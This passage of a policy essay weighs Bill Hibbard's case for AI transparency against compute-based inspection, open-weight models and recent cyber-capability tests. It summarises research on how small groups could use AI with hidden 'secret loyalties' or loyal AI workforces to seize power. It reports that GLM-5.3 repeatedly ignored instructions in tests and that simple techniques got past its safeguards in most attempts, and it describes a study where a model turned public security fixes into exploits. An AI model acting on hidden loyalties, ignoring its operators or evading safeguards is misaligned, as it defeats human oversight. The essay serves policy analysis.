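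He also came to take the misuse objection more seriously. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (November 2016), he called it "a valid objection" and wrote that governments must match transparency with an effort to detect and analyze all powerful AI systems. He compared this effort to the search for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he listed the signs to look for: processors, network bandwidth, electricity, and the interactions through which an AI gathers data.

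Hibbard never combined published designs and inspection by computing power in one scheme. A reconstruction from these texts might work as follows:

1. Developers of advanced AI publish their designs and disclose what they use the systems for.
2. Inspectors examine projects more closely as their computing power increases, and check that the published design is the one that is running.
3. Governments search for undeclared projects by looking for heavy use of chips, electricity and data.
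4. Outside experts use the published designs to check the inspectors' work.

Hibbard's 2003 draft regulation let only inspectors and reviewers see the designs. The reconstruction improves on it by combining inspection with openness. Openness would make it harder for industry to capture the inspectors, and inspection would catch a company that published false code. The reconstruction still needs a rule about what inspectors may forbid, because without one Dr. Amoral would pass every inspection.

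Goertzel, Hibbard's partner in the petition, had doubted that governments could carry out the third step. He and Pitt wrote in 2012 that once human-level AI was plainly within reach, monitoring its development would be "next to impossible". They pointed out that other countries can observe a nuclear test from a distance but would find it much harder to discover a secret AI project. They also thought a ban could push the research toward countries that cared less about safety.

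### How long does size give a project away?

Whether Hibbard or Goertzel was right depends partly on how long dangerous projects have to be large. As algorithmic efficiency improves, later developers can reach the same capability with less computation.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, to compare AI models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. The statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and an AI model scores 50% when the two are equal. The paper estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years (10^26 / 6^3).

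Earlier estimates were lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also gives threefold, which is near the top of its own range of tenfold every two to five years, or 1.6 to 3.2 times a year.

The table converts these rates into numbers of NVIDIA Rubin processors, assuming a 90-day run at the 4 × 10^15 operations per second that NVIDIA lists for 16-bit arithmetic:

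| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Rubin processors for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | about 3,200 |
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10^25 | about 800 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 120 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 15 |

Real training runs fall short of the listed speed, so they would need more processors, but the proportions would be the same. An inspector has a good chance of finding 3,200 of these machines in one place but very little chance of finding 15. If the sixfold rate lasted another three years, one processor could do the job in about six days. Hardware also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Combined with sixfold efficiency gains, that would cut the cost of the computation by a factor of about 475 in three years.

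These rates are averages over many abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall faster or more slowly. Even at threefold a year, projects that would once have exceeded a fixed compute threshold would soon fall below it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored computing has to grow, or start out large. Eventually this would mean inspecting computers owned by thousands of ordinary businesses.

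Detection by size still works for the most powerful systems of the day, because their owners can use the same improvements on far larger computers. This helps with Hibbard's main fear, since an elite that wants to dominate society needs an advantage over everyone else. But it doesn't answer the misuse objection, because an AI that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after better systems appear, and by then many more people can afford to build that AI.

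Publishing designs would probably speed this spread, because a small group benefits from a better method only once it learns it. In 2017 Hibbard argued that the effect would be minor. He quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who said that data protects a company from competitors better than algorithms do, and that better algorithms give a lead of only a year or so. But at the rate Ho and colleagues found, a year's lead in algorithms is equivalent to having six times as much computing power. The need for data may not expose a secret project either, since a developer can train a model on stored copies of public text.

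Bostrom pointed out that a rule against trade secrets could reduce companies' incentive to invest in research. Compulsory publication might then spread existing methods faster but slow the discovery of new ones.

### From Asilomar to Amodei

In a 2017 article, Hibbard explained why he would not sign the Asilomar principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI. Only two called for transparency, one about why an AI had caused harm and the other about the use of AI in judicial decisions. The rest called for good things such as respect for human values, but he argued that people disagree about what those are, and that the public would have to trust a technological elite to settle the disagreements.

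Hibbard told *On Wisconsin* (2018), his university's alumni magazine, "I want the people developing those systems to be required to disclose." In *We Need AI Transparency* (2019), he allowed that national security might require an exception, but never for AI that interacts with the public. He conceded that openness would help attackers find weaknesses in AI-based cyber-defenses, but thought the loss of human freedom was a greater danger. He also doubted that regulators could anticipate what AI would do, which is one reason he kept arguing for disclosure.

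His broadest proposal, in *Preserving Human Freedom in the Information Age* (2020), was to give every person access to the source code and design documents of any information equipment that affected them or held information about them. He admitted that most people could make no use of the code, but expected experts to explain it to them, as they do with internet security. Military systems could stay secret only if they exchanged information with no one but uniformed personnel.

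The same proposal would have ended anonymous speech and let machines alert prosecutors to possible offenses. This is hard to reconcile with his 2003 criticism of copyright-protection chips, because a government can more easily find a dissident who has to sign every message.

In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), Hibbard proposed a simpler means of enforcement, under which any AI that communicates with the public over the internet must be totally transparent or lose its access. Developers would publish source code, design documents and training procedures, along with the goals and instructions that owners give their systems. He rejected relying on auditors who keep the details secret, because he thought the stakes were too high to trust any small group.

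This rule depends on contact with the public and does not mention computing power. It targets mass persuasion, the outcome Hibbard feared most, which requires reaching people. The rule would not apply to someone who downloads a published design and uses it privately to plan an attack, because they never have to connect it to the public.

Hibbard's list of writings has a one-line entry for June 2025, noting that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "advocates for AI transparency". Amodei meant something much narrower than Hibbard did. The Hill quotes him as writing that transparency would help the United States make rapid progress and "beat China". Publishing designs would hardly serve that goal, because China could copy them. Amodei later explained that developers should have to disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and report critical safety incidents.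 Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed applying such rules only to the largest systems and developers. Under rules like these, a company would have to tell the public how it tested its AI but could keep the design secret.

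## Does the argument hold for today's open-weight models?

Some developers publish part of a design by releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. In 2008 Hibbard thought of a design as something people could read. Programmers can read source code because it consists of explicit instructions, but, as All Things Open explains, a model's weights come from patterns in its training data. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters. Reading them at one per second would take about 10,000 years and would teach the reader almost nothing about how the model behaves.

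### What a weights-only release leaves out

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, has a separate definition for AI. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To do so, they need the weights, the complete code, and detailed information about the training data. That information must be enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", but the developer doesn't have to publish the data itself.

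| Part of the system | Required by the definition? | In a weights-only release? | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the training data and how the developer chose and filtered it | Yes | No | See what the developer wanted the model to learn |
| Training code and settings | Yes | No | See how the developer trained the model, and repeat it |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Usually | Run the model |
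| Weights | Yes | Yes | Run, test and modify the model |

Hibbard's argument about corruption requires the public to see the builders' decisions, most of which are in the data and training code. A weights-only release publishes the working model but keeps the data and code secret. It therefore carries the misuse risk Hibbard acknowledged while providing little of the transparency he wanted.

A full release would help, but it would not make today's models as readable as the designs of 2008, because people could know what data a model was trained on and still not know what it learned. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) point out that AI systems are too complex to divide simply into open and closed, so it is more useful to ask which parts of a system the public needs for a given purpose.

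### Concentrated power

Open weights take some power away from suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen reported in November that startups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, customizable and competitive with leading American systems.

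Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded.

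The chairmen nevertheless saw a new form of dependence. They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because a downloaded model keeps working without help from its developer. But it soon falls behind newer models, and its users then need someone to train a better one. The chairmen noted that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

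Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that openness lets people examine existing models and build on them, but building a large new model still takes chips, data, labor and money that a few companies control. They conclude that openness alone does not break up this concentration.

More recent figures suggest that catching up takes much less computation than leading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Kimi scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Training it took about one-eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. About 190 of NVIDIA's Rubin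 processors could do the computation for Kimi in 90 days at their listed 16-bit speed. Many organizations could afford that, though they would also need the staff and the data.

The House chairmen attributed some of this progress to major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If they are right, the developers catching up cheaply still depend on others paying to build the leading models.

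*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, which was Hibbard's main fear. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, so they would no longer need other people's cooperation, much as with robot soldiers. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, describes heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters.

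Open weights would offer little protection against the loyal workforce. The public would need to know what orders the government's systems accept and from whom. That is closer to Hibbard's later demand to know what AI is used for. Open weights would help more against secret loyalties, because independent experts could examine the weights. But a loyalty hidden among billions of numbers is hard to find, and an auditor would also want the training data and code. Davidson and colleagues recommended such audits, along with enforced rules against misuse and more oversight of leading projects.

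To counter exclusive access, they proposed sharing the most advanced systems with several parties and having governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. This would let institutions check one another without giving the systems to everyone. Open weights are a weaker check because the public gets models that trail the best ones, and a group planning a coup would use the best models it had.

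Open weights might even make some coups easier. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once open models have strong hacking abilities, a smaller group of people will be able to cause targeted disruption at an opportune moment. This is plausible for the first stage of a coup, but people who can disable a government's computers still have to get others to obey them.

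### Finding errors

Outsiders have found many faults in open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions when the security firm Irregular tested it in October 2026. The model also completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

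Testers can find faults like these just by using a model, whether it is open or closed. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research requires the weights, including some by its own Model Transparency team. Having the weights also lets researchers keep using a version that the developer can't change or withdraw. AISI did not compare what researchers find with and without the weights, so its account supports Hibbard's claim but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

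Finding an error in released weights does not fix it. The developer of a closed model can correct the version everyone uses, but people who prefer the faulty version of an open model can keep it. They can also remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody is watching.

Anthropic took the opposite approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish. It gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Zhipu reported using GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about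 40 years old, across 269 projects.

These companies were reporting on their own products, and the two counts are not directly comparable. The results still complicate Hibbard's argument, because they show that a small, selected group can find many errors without public access to the model. Zhipu searched system kernels and browser engines, which are often open source, so many people may have had the chance to find those flaws and missed them. One capable machine may now find errors better than a large number of human readers.

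But these were errors in other people's software. Hibbard wanted the public to find errors in the AI itself. Restricted release makes that harder and leaves the developer to decide who counts as a trustworthy defender. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu chose a middle course, holding back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then releasing them to everyone.

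### Staying ahead

Hibbard's answer to misuse was that benign builders would stay ahead of malicious ones. One way to estimate any such lead is to find the closed model that an open model matches and count the months between their releases. AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. It also tested models on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

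Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's own estimates, including Barry's hacking comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI's comparison matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

| Source | Ability | Open models compared | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models up to October 2025 | About 3 |
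| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's earlier tests had put open models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking for most of 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warned that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have. The method also leaves out closed models that companies use internally before release, so the closed models' true lead is probably longer.

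Hibbard expected benign people to stay ahead using a design that everyone shared. Today's leading developers instead keep their weights secret, and their lead is not evidence that they are benign.

A lead of a few months helps defenders only if they use it. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison. CAISI, which has no such interest, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

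In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's code before users receive them. The researchers gave the model this public information and up to 48 hours for each attempt. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. None of the companies providing access to the model blocked the work.

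The $1,000 covers only the final attack. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in all on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. They spent roughly the same amount on Google's Chrome without success. They made no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders. Their work also helped Firefox's users, because they told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it.

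This experiment shows a drawback of open source that Hibbard did not discuss. Anyone who can read the code can also read the security fixes, and an attacker may use them to exploit the flaws before most users have installed the fixes. Ament and colleagues recommended that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Hibbard could accept this brief exception to openness without giving up his main argument.

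Criminals have apparently used open models too. The House chairmen cited public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, using an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These reports are evidence of real harm, but they don't show how much more the attacker could do with the model than without it.

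Hibbard expected "good guy" AIs to stop the bad ones, and there is also some support for this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A better model would solve only part of the hospital's problem, which is installing and managing its defenses.

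The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House program reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly does not cover open ones. The program falls well short of the search for all powerful AI systems that Hibbard wanted.

### The forecasts of 2008

Hibbard thought AI would progress gradually up to human level, and so far it has. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 at 158 in April 2026. People have had years to get used to machines that talk, but much less warning of particular abilities. Hibbard's "plenty of time" was too optimistic for anyone who has to protect a hospital or a bank from hackers. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and by August a comparable model was available for download.

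He was also right that political debate would begin before machines matched people at everything. Congress is investigating AI models, and government laboratories test them. But he wanted a broad public movement for AI that benefits everyone, while the House chairmen were mainly concerned with competition from China. Among other things, they recommended building an American alternative to the Chinese models. That might produce more open models, but it would not make their owners answer to the public.

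Hibbard's forecast that democracies would lead holds for closed models, where American companies are ahead, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, a one-party state. In Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 152, and OpenAI's own open-weight model from August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scored 141.

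Hibbard's assumption that democratic governments would have the most resources has held up worst. The leading models on Epoch AI's list come from companies, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. Government spending is harder to total because states also support AI indirectly. The House chairmen, for example, said Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing.

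Democratic governments have mostly tested, bought and regulated AI that companies build. They could still gain control by law, since a government can inspect a data center or take it over without having paid for it. But a government that has to take the most capable AI from a company may not get it in time to stop misuse.
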